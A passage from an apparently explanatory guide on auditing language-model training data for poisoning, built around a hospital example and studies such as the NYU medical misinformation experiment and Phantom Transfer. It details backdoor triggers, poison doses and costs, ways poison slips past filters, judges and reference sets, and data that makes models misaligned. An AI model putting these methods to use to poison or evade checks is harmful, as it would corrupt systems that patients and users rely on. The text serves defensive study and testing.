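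Full gradients also take up a lot of storage. At two bytes per number, one gradient for a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes, so the gradients for the hospital's 40,000 purchased question-and-answer pairs would take up 560 terabytes. A random projection can compress each gradient to about 4,000 numbers while roughly preserving the angles between gradients, which reduces the total to about a third of a gigabyte.

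### High losses and disagreeing models

OWASP lists several further techniques under other controls. One is the TRIM algorithm, which trains a model, sets aside the items with the largest errors, trains again on the rest, and repeats this until the selection stops changing. It can remove sabotage that contradicts most of the data. Against a backdoor, it may keep the poisoned items and remove legitimate but rare ones, because a consistent trigger is often easy to learn and so produces small errors, while rare cases produce large ones.

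Another technique is to divide the training data at random, train a model on each part, and treat disagreement between the models as a sign of poisoning. OWASP cautions that this becomes less effective as the number of poisoned samples grows. A random division also tends to give each model a similar number of poisoned samples. If 250 poisoned documents are spread over five models, each gets about 50, which may be too few for any of them to learn the backdoor. With 2,500, all five would probably learn it. In both cases the models agree, so the test misses the poisoning. Dividing the data by source would detect poisoning better, because one bad supplier would then affect only one model, which could be compared with the others.

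### Precision when poison is rare

A detector's precision is the share of flagged items that really are poisoned. It depends on how common poison is as well as on the detector. If *k* of *N* items are poisoned, and the detector flags a share *d* of the poison and a share *f* of the clean items, then

precision = *dk* / (*dk* + *f*(*N* − *k*))

Suppose 250 of a million documents are poisoned, and the detector catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 225 poisoned documents and 9,998 clean ones. Of the roughly 10,200 flagged documents, only about 2% are poisoned.

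That is still much better than a random spot check, where 10,200 documents would include two or three poisoned ones. At a minute each, one person could read the flagged documents in about 170 hours. But a reviewer who has dismissed several hundred false alarms in a row may also dismiss a real one.

The company could skip the review and delete everything flagged. It would lose 1% of its clean documents, probably including many of the rarest. It would still have 25 poisoned documents, probably too few for a pre-training backdoor like the one in the 250-document experiment. But an attacker who expected the filter could plant 2,500 documents, and about 250 would get through.

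OWASP suggests two thresholds, a strict one for removing items automatically and a looser one for raising alerts. If the strict threshold caught 40% of the poisoned documents and 0.01% of the clean ones, the program would delete 100 of each without anyone reading them. The looser threshold would flag about 10,000 more for review, 125 of them poisoned.

Sorting the alerts by source can reveal more than reading them one at a time. If all 250 poisoned documents came from a forum that supplied 2,000 documents, the detector would flag 12% of the forum's documents and 1% of documents from other sources. A rate twelve times higher than normal is a good reason for the company to examine the forum or leave it out, even though no single flagged document proves anything.

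### A seeded test for the hospital

All these calculations need *d*, the share of poison caught, and the only way to measure it is to plant poison and count how much is caught. OWASP recommends testing detectors on data sets known to contain poison, and mastepanoski's steps for INF-05 include checking whether the pipeline accepts malicious samples.

The auditor starts with the hospital's exposure map and writes poisoned examples for each route on it. In some, the text could turn into random characters after a rare string. Others could give a fluent but wrong answer whenever a question mentions a particular clinic. The wrong answer can be something harmless, such as a fictitious telephone extension, as long as the filter is as likely to detect it as it would be to detect dangerous advice.

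Testers should insert the poison where an attacker would. For systems that look up documents, OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends adding poisoned documents through a wiki edit, a shared drive or whatever access an attacker would realistically have. At the hospital, testers should put planted pairs into a mock delivery from the data company and submit false corrections through a test clinician's account. Writing the poison straight to the final training file would bypass the filter and leave it untested.

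For backdoors, the amounts should be numbers rather than percentages. Sensible choices for a fine-tuning set are 10, 50 and 250 items, because fine-tuning attacks have worked with a few dozen. For sabotage, shares such as 1% and 5% make more sense. The hospital then trains three models for each kind and amount of poison:

- one on the clean data, to measure how often the planted behaviour occurs anyway
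- one on the poisoned data with the filter switched off, to confirm that the attack works
- one on whatever the filter lets through

A low attack success rate with the filter on is evidence that the filter helped only if the poison works without it. The run without the filter is needed to check this, but it is easy to leave out because training a model that everyone expects to be bad seems pointless.

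Suppose the auditor plants 200 pairs of each kind in separate copies of the 40,000 purchased pairs, and the planted behaviour never occurs in the model trained on clean data. The results might look like this:

| Poison planted | Caught | Left in the data | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 pairs with random characters | 196 | 4 | 97% | 0% |
| 200 pairs with fluent wrong answers | 60 | 140 | 92% | 89% |

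Overall, the filter caught 256 of 400 planted pairs, or 64%. Reporting only that figure would hide that the filter stops one attack and does almost nothing against the other. In the second row, it removed 30% of the poison but lowered the attack success rate by only three percentage points, because the remaining 140 pairs were enough for the attack to work. The auditor should also report the false positive rate.

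Rewording the planted items shows whether the filter detects a type of poison or just one phrase. For prompt injection, OWASP recommends variations such as synonyms and different encodings, but notes that passing these tests mostly shows resistance to low-effort attacks. The same caution applies to training data, as later experiments on fine-tuning filters show how poison can get past even a filter built to look for it.

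A developer of a large base model can't afford dozens of full training runs and has to test smaller models instead, which may give misleading results. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, one backdoor seldom worked in the smallest model but usually worked in the largest, so testing only the smallest would have badly underestimated the danger.

The test creates a risk that someone could accidentally train the live model on the planted data. The auditor should work on a separate copy, keep a hash of every planted item, and have the production pipeline reject any item with a matching hash.

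### Zero misses in 60 trials

A filter that catches all 60 planted items may still miss some in real use. If it misses a share *p* of such items, the chance that it catches all 60 is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. That chance is 4.6% when the true miss rate is 5%, so a perfect score is fairly strong evidence against a rate that high. But a perfect score is compatible with a true miss rate of 1%, since the chance is then 55%.

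This is usually reported as an upper limit at 95% confidence, which is the miss rate *p* at which a filter would have a 5% chance of a perfect score. For 60 trials the limit is 4.9%. An attacker who submitted 5,000 items to a filter with that miss rate would get about 240 through. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 trials without a miss, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. A single miss in 60 trials raises the limit to 7.7%.

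The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but planted items often aren't. If the auditor wrote three templates and made 20 copies of each with small changes, the filter may well treat all 20 copies of a template alike. The test is then closer to three trials than to 60, and the upper limit on the miss rate for three trials without a miss is 63%. Sixty items written separately by several people would be much better evidence. However many trials there are, the result applies only to the kinds of poison the auditor planted.

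The same arithmetic applies to attack success rates after retraining. In Hu and colleagues' low-dose run, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of test prompts. A test with 60 prompts would have had a 43% chance of producing no successes. OWASP advises testers of AI agents to report how often an attack succeeds rather than a single pass or fail, and not to dismiss a severe outcome because it was rare.

### Poisoning the reference set

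Most detectors need a reference set to define what is normal, and an attacker who can alter that set may not have to hide the poison. Suppose a company scores 1,000 clean items and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile, so that ten of them lie above it. An attacker then adds 20 poisoned items that score higher than every clean one. The top 1% of the 1,020 scores is now about ten items, all poisoned. The 99th percentile therefore falls in the middle of the poisoned items' scores, and about half of all similar items will pass.

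| Poisoned items added to 1,000 clean ones | Share of similar items that pass afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 0% |
| 20 | 49% |
| 50 | 79% |
| 100 | 89% |

The change lowers the company's false positive rate from 1% to nearly zero, because no clean item in the reference set is above the new threshold. Anyone who watches only the number of false alarms will think the detector has improved.

How likely this is depends on where the reference set comes from. A random sample of 1,000 from a million documents, 250 of them poisoned, would contain a poisoned document only about a fifth of the time, and one poisoned document hardly moves the threshold. The danger is greater if someone can write to the reference file directly, or if the company takes the whole set from one source that turns out to be bad. A company that adds each month's accepted records to the set is also open to a slower attack.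 Poison that scores just under the threshold gets in and raises the next threshold slightly, which then lets in poison that scores a little higher.

OWASP recommends protecting detectors and the data they rely on with separate environments and integrity checks. The company could collect the reference set from sources that don't feed its training data, require a second person to approve every change, and store hashes of the approved version. Thresholds based on the median are harder to shift, because twenty high scores among 1,020 move the median only from the clean items' 50th percentile to their 51st. But the false positive rate of such a threshold isn't known in advance, so the company has to measure it.

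It also helps to keep a locked collection of known poisoned items and run the detector on it after every threshold change. In the example with 20 added items, a detector that used to catch nearly all of the collection might now catch only half. The drop would reveal the tampering even if nobody had noticed the change to the reference set.

Other comparisons with supposedly clean data can fail in the same way. MOD-03 includes comparing a model with a clean baseline, but if both models learned from the same poisoned source, they may share the backdoor and behave alike. With RONI, if an attacker can add triggered frauds labelled "legitimate" to the test data, the poisoned training records appear to improve accuracy, so the result favours keeping them.

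## When ordinary evaluation misses the poison: a medical language model

A buyer who can't inspect a language model's training data often judges the model by its score on a benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers. In January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University reported an experiment in which benchmark scores failed to reveal poisoned training data (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Nature Medicine). They replaced part of the Pile, a large public collection of training text, with false medical articles, and compared models trained on the altered copies with models trained on clean data.

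### Two thousand false articles

The researchers chose 20 topics in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The technology news site TechSpot reports that the Pile contained over 14 million references to these 60 topics, in about 4.5% of its documents. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write the false articles. In the first experiments, they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one field. The resulting models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful text on medical subjects the attack hadn't targeted.

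The researchers then poisoned a smaller share of the training data. In an attack that targeted vaccines, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate, according to a passage from the study quoted in Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well*. Harmful content rose by 4.8%. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) notes that the reviewers who judged the models' text for harm had clinical expertise and did not know which model had written it.

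Carew, a physician who summarised the study for other doctors, gives a P value of 0.038. If the poison had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. That is fairly weak evidence by itself, but the differences at larger doses were in the same direction.

The researchers estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. They didn't carry out that attack, and the estimate assumes that the poison must make up the same share of the data in a larger model. If the number of poisoned articles matters instead, as in the 250-document study, 2,000 might be enough and would cost even less, but that study planted a backdoor rather than false beliefs. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) looked at debunked medical claims already in public training data and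 found that how often models made such claims correlated more strongly with the share of documents supporting them than with the number.

These prices cover only the writing, and the attacker still has to get the articles into the training data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 27.4% of the medical concepts in the data set came from unmoderated web sources. According to NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, invisible HTML code could also hide a fake article in a web page, so that a crawler collects text that no visitor sees. The pharmacists who review web pages at the hospital in the earlier example should therefore read the extracted text that will go into training, not the page in a browser.

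### Level scores, worse answers

The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the researchers used, so someone choosing between them by score would have had no reason to avoid the poisoned ones.

Ordinary evaluation can miss the poison partly because few benchmark questions concern the poisoned topic. Suppose ten questions in a 1,000-question test are about vaccines, and the poisoned model gets four more of them wrong than a clean model would. Its score falls by 0.4 percentage points. For a model that scores around 80%, the standard error on a test of that length is about 1.3 points, so the fall would look like noise.

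Multiple-choice questions also limit the mistakes a model can make. The planted claim may not be among the options, and the model only has to rank the right option first. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and measured how strongly they preferred the true capital. After a medium dose of these statements, their smallest model still got some facts right, so a test that records only the top choice would show no change on them. But for those facts, the true capital had fallen from about 100 million times as probable as the false one, per token, to only 1.2 times.

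In free text, a model has many more chances to go wrong. If a reply contains ten statements and each has a 1% chance of repeating a false claim, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. The wording of the question matters too. *Diagnosing our datasets* reports that every model tested denied that there was evidence of microchips in vaccines, but when asked *how* vaccines contain microchips, two of them gave technical-sounding explanations.

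### Later tests of benchmarks

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes poisoning during fine-tuning instead of pre-training. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 summaries of real patients' notes, once with normal answers and once with harmful ones, and tested both versions on data from 200 other patients. The last three columns show the difference between the poisoned and clean versions' benchmark scores, in percentage points.

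| Planted advice | Clean version | Poisoned version | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise against the COVID-19 vaccine | Recommended it to 99.5% | Recommended it to 20.4% | −3.1 | −3.7 | −2.0 |
| Prescribe a dangerous drug combination | Did so for 0.5% | Did so for 60.2% | −0.6 | −1.3 | −6.5 |
| Order unnecessary scans | Ordered an MRI for 45.5% | Ordered an MRI for 97.0% | +1.3 | +0.3 | +2.7 |

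Yang and colleagues describe the benchmark scores as similar, which is a little generous because the falls of 3.7 and 6.5 points are each more than three standard errors. These falls might have made an auditor who had the clean version suspicious, but not a buyer who saw only the poisoned model's scores. The model that ordered needless scans even scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart. The dose was also extreme, since every fine-tuning example was poisoned.

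Much smaller doses have since worked on simpler targets. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on 1,000 ordinary examples plus ten poisoned ones that inserted a chosen year, animal, place or name into a creative-writing task. When the task was writing poems, the attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average and 91.5% in the attacker's best case. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of 1.0 percentage point. The planted words appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers to other tasks, so a tester who never asked for a poem would have missed them.

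Poisoning does lower scores on some benchmarks. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further pre-trained language models on text in which false versions of facts partly or wholly replaced the true ones. More than 55% of answers flipped from true to false. Commonsense reasoning got worse, but results stayed largely the same on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Good results on alignment benchmarks are therefore no better evidence of clean data than good exam results.

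In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) expect tests of multi-step clinical reasoning to expose poisoned models more often than exam questions do. This is plausible, but they argue for it without testing it.

Attackers can also poison benchmarks and the training data offered for improving benchmark scores. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested whether a perplexity filter would catch poisoned questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. The filter was set to flag at most 5% of clean questions, and it caught 2.8% of the poisoned ones because they read more smoothly than the originals. Training data bought to raise a score should therefore have its own row in the exposure map.

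The models in the 2025 studies are now old, but newer ones haven't proved safer so far. Yang and colleagues found GPT-4o no more robust than GPT-4, and Llama-3.3 more susceptible than Llama-2. In October 2026 Tian and Rizoiu reported that false training also worked on newer open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Kimi-Linear-48B. None of these studies poisoned the leading commercial models of 2026.

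### Checking answers against a graph of medical facts

Alber and colleagues proposed checking what the model writes instead of trusting its score. They used a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts joined by established relations, such as "metformin – treats – type 2 diabetes". As TechSpot outlines the method, software recognises medical terms in the model's output and compares the phrases with the graph. A checker of this kind typically works in five steps:

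1. Find the medical terms in the answer.
2. Turn each statement into a triple of concept, relation and concept.
3. Match the terms to the graph's entries, so that "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" count as one concept.
4. Look up whether the graph contains that relation between the two concepts.
5. Flag the answer if any relation is missing.

An answer that recommended metformin for appendicitis would fail at the fourth step. The checker doesn't need access to the model's weights or training data, so a hospital could use it on a purchased model. NYU Langone says the checker runs on consumer hardware in near-real time.

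In the researchers' test, the checker caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines this share with precision (the share of flagged passages that were harmful), was 85.7%. These figures imply a precision of about 80%, slightly below the 81.3% that Artsi and colleagues report. If half the test passages were harmful, a checker with 80% precision also flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At those rates, in a hospital where 2% of drafts were harmful, only about one in 13 flagged drafts would be harmful.

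The method works only in fields where someone has already recorded settled facts. Medicine has many such facts, but a graph can't check opinions like the sort Graf and colleagues planted through web comments, such as whether Citroen makes better cars than Renault. Even in medicine, a graph will flag a correct new treatment until someone adds it, and may pass an outdated one that nobody has removed. The graph is also a reference set, so anyone who can edit it can make a false claim pass.

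Some harmful answers contain no false relation. Yang and colleagues' poisoned models recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease. Ibuprofen does relieve pain, but it can harm these patients. A model can also discourage vaccination by listing real side effects and leaving out the benefits. A simple graph of relations would miss both problems, as well as a wrong dose if the graph doesn't record doses.

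### What to test besides the benchmark score

An evaluation should start with a comparison. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the lowest dose in the medical study, but that figure is hard to interpret without the clean model's error rate. Artsi and colleagues describe hospitals running a new version alongside the current one and logging its answers without showing them to anyone. The hospital could do this with each monthly update. It should also keep the first approved version for comparison, because slow poisoning might change little from one month to the next.

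An earlier version of the model isn't always a fair baseline, since further training can lower scores even when all the data is true. When Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5-9B on false capitals, its MMLU score fell by 4.39 points. A model given the same amount of training on true capitals scored only 0.31 points higher than the one trained on false capitals. To find out whether a new data source caused a change, the hospital can train a second model in the same way, with trusted examples in place of that source.

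Next, clinicians should review free-text answers on the topics where an error would do most harm and where the exposure map shows that outsiders could alter the data. They should read answers from both models in random order, without knowing which model wrote each one. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* offers seven error categories for such a review, including outdated facts, invented references, faulty reasoning and unsafe recommendations. Using another language model for this review is risky. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to tell clean answers from malicious ones, its accuracy was below 1%.

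The number of answers to review depends on the size of the effect. If a share *p*₁ of the clean model's answers is harmful and a share *p*₂ of the suspect model's, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level takes about this many answers from each model:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 680 answers from each model, while detecting a rise from 10% to 40% takes about 30. A review of 50 answers could find an attack as blunt as the one on GPT-4o but would probably miss one as subtle as the 0.001% dose.

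Reviewers should look for the meaning of a planted claim as well as its wording. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had in fact charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. Of the models' 36 answers, 15 asserted arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Only seven of the 15 gave the posts' figure of 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight.

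Auditors should test by subgroup because an average can hide an attack on one group, such as patients with kidney disease, just as a benchmark score can hide one on vaccines. They can keep the medical details the same and change one thing about the patient. Artsi and colleagues describe a study that ran 1,000 emergency cases through nine models with 32 different social and demographic profiles. It found large unjustified differences, such as far more mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients. Nobody had deliberately poisoned those models, so a gap between groups isn't proof of an attack, and the auditor has to compare it with the gap in a clean model. The same test can vary the clinic, the drug or the language. To find backdoors, auditors also use scanners that search for triggers directly.

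If the hospital finds poison and retrains the model on correct information, it should test whether the model's answers lead to correct decisions, as well as whether the model gets the facts right. Tian and Rizoiu did this with a game in which a fixed rule picked a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's yes-or-no answers. In one set of runs, the retrained models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, yet their answers led to the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Models that had never been poisoned reached 88.4% after the same retraining. The drop was much smaller when the poison had appeared alongside the true statements instead of replacing them.

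## Testing filters on fine-tuning data: the Phantom Transfer study

Tests of a finished model can miss poison, so many organisations also try to filter it out before fine-tuning. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) tested 11 such defences against one attack. None stopped it consistently, even when the filter had a full description of the attack.

The attack makes a model favour a subject the attacker chooses, which in the study was Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers fine-tuned four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2) on short answers that another language model had written to everyday requests. The data appears only to train a model to be brief. One poisoned example explains what an API is with the words "A software intermediary."

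The main version of the attack has no trigger, so the attack success rate is the share of 50 questions, such as which country is the model's favourite, that the model answers by naming the attacker's subject. This rate averaged 0.25% for models trained on clean answers and 51% for models trained on the poisoned answers.

### Two kinds of defender

In the basic setting, the defender watches for poisoning but knows neither the method nor the target. In the oracle setting, the defender knows both. No real defender knows that much, so a filter that fails in the oracle setting is unlikely to do better in practice.

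The word-frequency filter removes any item containing a word that is unusually common compared with a reference set. In the basic setting, the reference is a set of ordinary answers. In the oracle setting, it is a clean version of the same data, so the poison is the only difference. The other filter is a language model acting as a judge. The basic judge reads up to 1,000 examples, notes suspicious themes, then checks every item for them. The oracle judge starts from a description of the attack and a list of signs to look for.

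The researchers also had a language model paraphrase every answer, which changes the wording but removes no items. As a control, they deleted 10% of the items at random. The table shows averages over 16 combinations of model and target.

| Defence | Share of poisoned items removed | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 51% |
| Random removal | 10% | 56% |
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1–5.1% | 52% |
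| Word frequency, oracle | 4.3–5.4% | 53% |
| Judge, basic | 0.1–1.2% | 53% |
| Judge, oracle | 1.4–5.8% | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | 0% | 36% |

Deleting data at random should not strengthen an attack, so the rise from 51% to 56% is probably noise. Given noise of that size, only the oracle judge and paraphrasing seem to have helped. Draganov and colleagues call both reductions marginal, which understates the effect of paraphrasing. It did better than random removal in 15 of the 16 combinations and cut the average by about a third, to 36%, though that is still more than a hundred times the rate in clean models.

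Every item in these data sets was poisoned, so the false positive rates had to come from a separate clean set. The basic word-frequency filter flagged 3.6% of the clean items, slightly less than the share of poisoned items it flagged. The basic judge flagged 7.8% of the clean items, a larger share than in any of the poisoned sets.

A filter that removes equal shares of clean and poisoned items leaves the poisoned share of the data unchanged. If 40% of the data is poisoned and the filter deletes 5% of each kind, 40% of the remainder is still poisoned. This matters because the attack depends on the poisoned share rather than the number of poisoned items, unlike the backdoor in the 250-document experiment. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000.

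The filters were sound enough to catch other attacks. Both basic filters caught every poisoned item in a published attack that inserts the unusual word "BadMagick". The oracle judge also caught all the poisoned items in four subtler attacks, including one that hides answers to multiple-choice questions in the names of flowers. An organisation that tested its filter only on attacks like these would measure a detection rate of 100%.

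Four other detectors looked for clusters or outliers in representations, including the spectral signatures and activation clustering described earlier. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the attack succeeded between 50% and 63% of the time on average, compared with 63% with no defence. But this was a weak test of these methods, because the representations came from a general sentence-comparison model that hadn't been trained on the poisoned data, and there was no clean majority for the poisoned items to stand out from.

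The last defence was a classifier trained on labelled samples of the actual poison. It sorted single answers into five groups (clean, or one of the four targets) with 40% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it cut the attack success rate for Stalin, the target whose data it recognised best, from 65% to zero, but left the rates for the other three targets at 34% to 56%.

### Auditing the models afterwards

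The researchers then audited the models trained to favour Reagan, along with a backdoored version that favours Catholicism when the user mentions Reagan. One method was Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions the audited model and another scores the conversation. In a pre-fill audit, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and lets the model finish it. The simplest method was to ask the model directly about its loyalties and favourite things. GPT-5 judged whether the responses to the pre-fills and direct questions seemed abnormal.

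| Audit | Models without a trigger | Backdoored models | Clean Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri, "needs attention" score out of 10 | 6.2–7.8 | 6.2–7.8 | 6.4 |
| Pre-fill, judged off | 60–100% | 10–50% | 40% |
| Direct questions, judged off | 100% | 0–80% | 30% in the first test, 10% in the second |

Direct questions worked best on the models without a trigger, but had a false positive rate of 30%. If one model in 20 were poisoned, only about 15% of the models this audit flagged would be poisoned. The judge also seldom identified what was wrong. It mentioned Reagan in 40% of its explanations for GPT-4.1, 30% for Gemma-3 and none for the other two. For the backdoored models, it never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism.

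An ordinary benchmark showed clearer signs of a problem than Petri did. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on clean answers and between 23% and 36% after training on the poisoned ones. When a different model had written both sets of answers, the gap was smaller, with scores of 70% after clean training and 56% to 63% after poisoned training. The medical study found no such drop, so auditors can't rely on benchmark scores to reveal poisoning.

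### Why no single item looks suspicious

The filters most likely fail because each answer carries only a very slight bias, which training adds up over thousands of answers. If the poison shifted some feature of the wording by 0.02 standard deviations, a filter set to flag 5% of clean items would flag 5.2% of poisoned ones. But the feature's average over 52,000 poisoned items would differ from the clean average by 0.02 × √52,000 ≈ 4.6 standard errors, which is far too much to be chance.

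An auditor could use the same averaging to compare a whole batch with trusted answers to the same questions. But they would need to know which feature to measure, and the comparison could show only that the batch is bad, not which items to delete.

Another explanation is that a few revealing items cause most of the attack's effect. The researchers' follow-up post, *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, reports that readers of an early account noticed repeated references to "forging ahead" and crushing dissent in the pro-Stalin data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) also objects that the early data still contained associations with its targets. If such items were the main cause, the oracle judge should have stopped the attack, because it had instructions to remove anything even loosely related to the target. But it lowered the success rate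 by only eight points compared with random removal.

Quirks in one model's choice of words can explain only part of the effect. Such quirks are a leading explanation for subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, written by another model that has the trait. But subliminal learning mostly works when both models started from the same base model, while Phantom Transfer works between different model families and largely survives paraphrasing.

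Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations in pre-training, such as one between a way of framing things and a political outlook. This would fit their finding that answers to open-ended requests carried more of the influence than answers to factual questions. But they admit they can't identify the poison in the data, even though they know the target.

The attack also has limits. When the researchers tried it with 30 public figures, the success rate rose by more than ten percentage points for only ten of them in the largest Gemma-3 model and for only five in the smallest. All these tests measured preferences, not dangerous behaviour. Nobody tested whether human reviewers would notice a pattern that the judges missed.

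### When clean data strengthens the poison

Common advice is to dilute suspect data with clean data, which can weaken Phantom Transfer if the defender has enough trusted data. Dilution made little difference in the 250-document experiment. One reader of the follow-up post suggested this was because clean examples counteract a preference that affects all of a model's answers but can't counteract a backdoor, since they don't contain its rare trigger.

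Diluting poisoned data with clean data strengthens some backdoors, as Clarke and colleagues found with the number lists described earlier. Longer training doesn't explain the effect. A model trained only on the poisoned lists for as many steps still never answered in German, and even 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German answers. The team found the same pattern in other settings.

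| Training data | Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poison without the clean examples | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists (Gemma-3-4b) | Answers in German | 0% | 98.7% |
| Obsolete bird names (Qwen3-8B) | Writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game their grading (Qwen3-8B) | Gives misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
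| Images of handwritten digits | Misreads digits that the attacker never poisoned | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The effect on misalignment is much smaller than the others, and the model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time before any training. This effect is still the most worrying, because the model behaved almost normally without the trigger.

A data set of fixed size is most dangerous when only part of it is poisoned. Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on 30,000 number lists, answered 58.7% of triggered prompts in German when 30% of the lists were poisoned. It answered none in German when all or none of the lists were poisoned.

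Clarke and colleagues express their explanation, the contrast that clean examples provide, as a simple statistical model. With only poisoned examples, training tends to link the odd behaviour to the task, which is a more prominent feature than the trigger. Clean examples of the same task rule that out and leave the trigger. If *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples and *n*𝒸 the number of clean ones, the share of the behaviour that carries over is

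*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*𝒸))

*q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task (*a*) and to the trigger (*c*). With the team's illustrative values (*a* = 50, *c* = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is 3% without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones (*q* = 0) leaves it at 3%.

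The experiments broadly support this. In the misalignment test, replacing the matching clean data with general instructions lowered the rate from 15.7% to 9.7%, and replacing it with maths problems lowered it to 6.0%. But fine-tuning data usually consists of similar examples from several sources, so an organisation can't easily avoid combining poisoned data with matching clean data. The hospital plans to mix purchased question-and-answer pairs with its clinicians' corrections, which have much the same format.

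The evidence comes mostly from two small language models and from poison the researchers designed themselves. They did not test pre-training, or full fine-tuning of larger models. So adding clean data doesn't always help an attacker, but an auditor shouldn't accept dilution as a control unless someone has tested it.

### Later defences

Several teams have since looked for better defences, mostly against subliminal learning. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) used gradients to estimate how much each training item contributed to a model's new preference for an animal. Even their most consistent method couldn't rank whole items reliably. In three of nine model-animal combinations, the items it ranked highest had no clearly greater effect than those it ranked lowest. Ranking single tokens worked better, probably because influential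 tokens are few and scattered across many items. In one case, the top 10% of tokens had the same effect as the whole data set.

Another approach is to limit what the model can learn. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) restricted how far training could move a model towards a particular trait, which cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%. Both this method and the gradient-based ranking require the defender to know which trait to look for.

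In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement. They fine-tuned copies of a model on several unrelated data sets from the same data-generating model and compared the changes in the weights. A hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way each time. The changes produced by learning a skill vary more, because a skill matters more for some tasks than for others. In simplified form, the method divides the average change in each direction by the variance of that change.

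Suppose three data sets move the weights by 10, 2 and 6 in a direction that represents a skill, and by 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8 in one that represents a trait. The averages are 6 and 1, and the variances are about 10.7 and 0.027. Dividing each average by its variance gives a score of 0.56 for the skill and 37.5 for the trait, so the trait scores much higher even though its average shift is smaller.

Removing that direction eliminated the animal preferences with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. Exaggerating it made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so an auditor can identify the trait. But the method always finds a direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so someone has to inspect the result. The team tested it on one 7-billion-parameter model and did not test it on backdoors.

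### Which suppliers and data-generating models to trust

Filters are still worth running because they cost little and catch cruder poison. But they can't be the only control on the calibration stage, because checking records one by one can pass every record in a harmful data set. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) likewise found that training data could pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned.

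The auditor therefore has to find out who or what wrote the data. If a supplier used a language model, its records should name the exact version, any standing instructions the model had, and the people who could change those instructions. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking provenance and testing the data-generating model itself for unwanted traits. In their experiments, a model that preferred dolphins paraphrased 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. Training on the paraphrases raised another model's preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points. The rise was 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins.

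A model used to paraphrase training data as a defence could therefore introduce a trait of its own. An organisation should use a paraphrasing model that it has tested, and list it in the exposure map like any other source.

Choosing a data-generating model from a different family than the model in training should reduce the risk of subliminal learning, but it wouldn't stop Phantom Transfer. A clean result from a few questions about preferences wouldn't show that the data is safe, either. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a model's data can also pass on a backdoor, although this depends heavily on the set-up, and a backdoored data-generating model may seem normal in tests.

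For the hospital, the most useful test of its 40,000 purchased pairs would be to fine-tune three copies of its model.

| Training data | What the copy is for |
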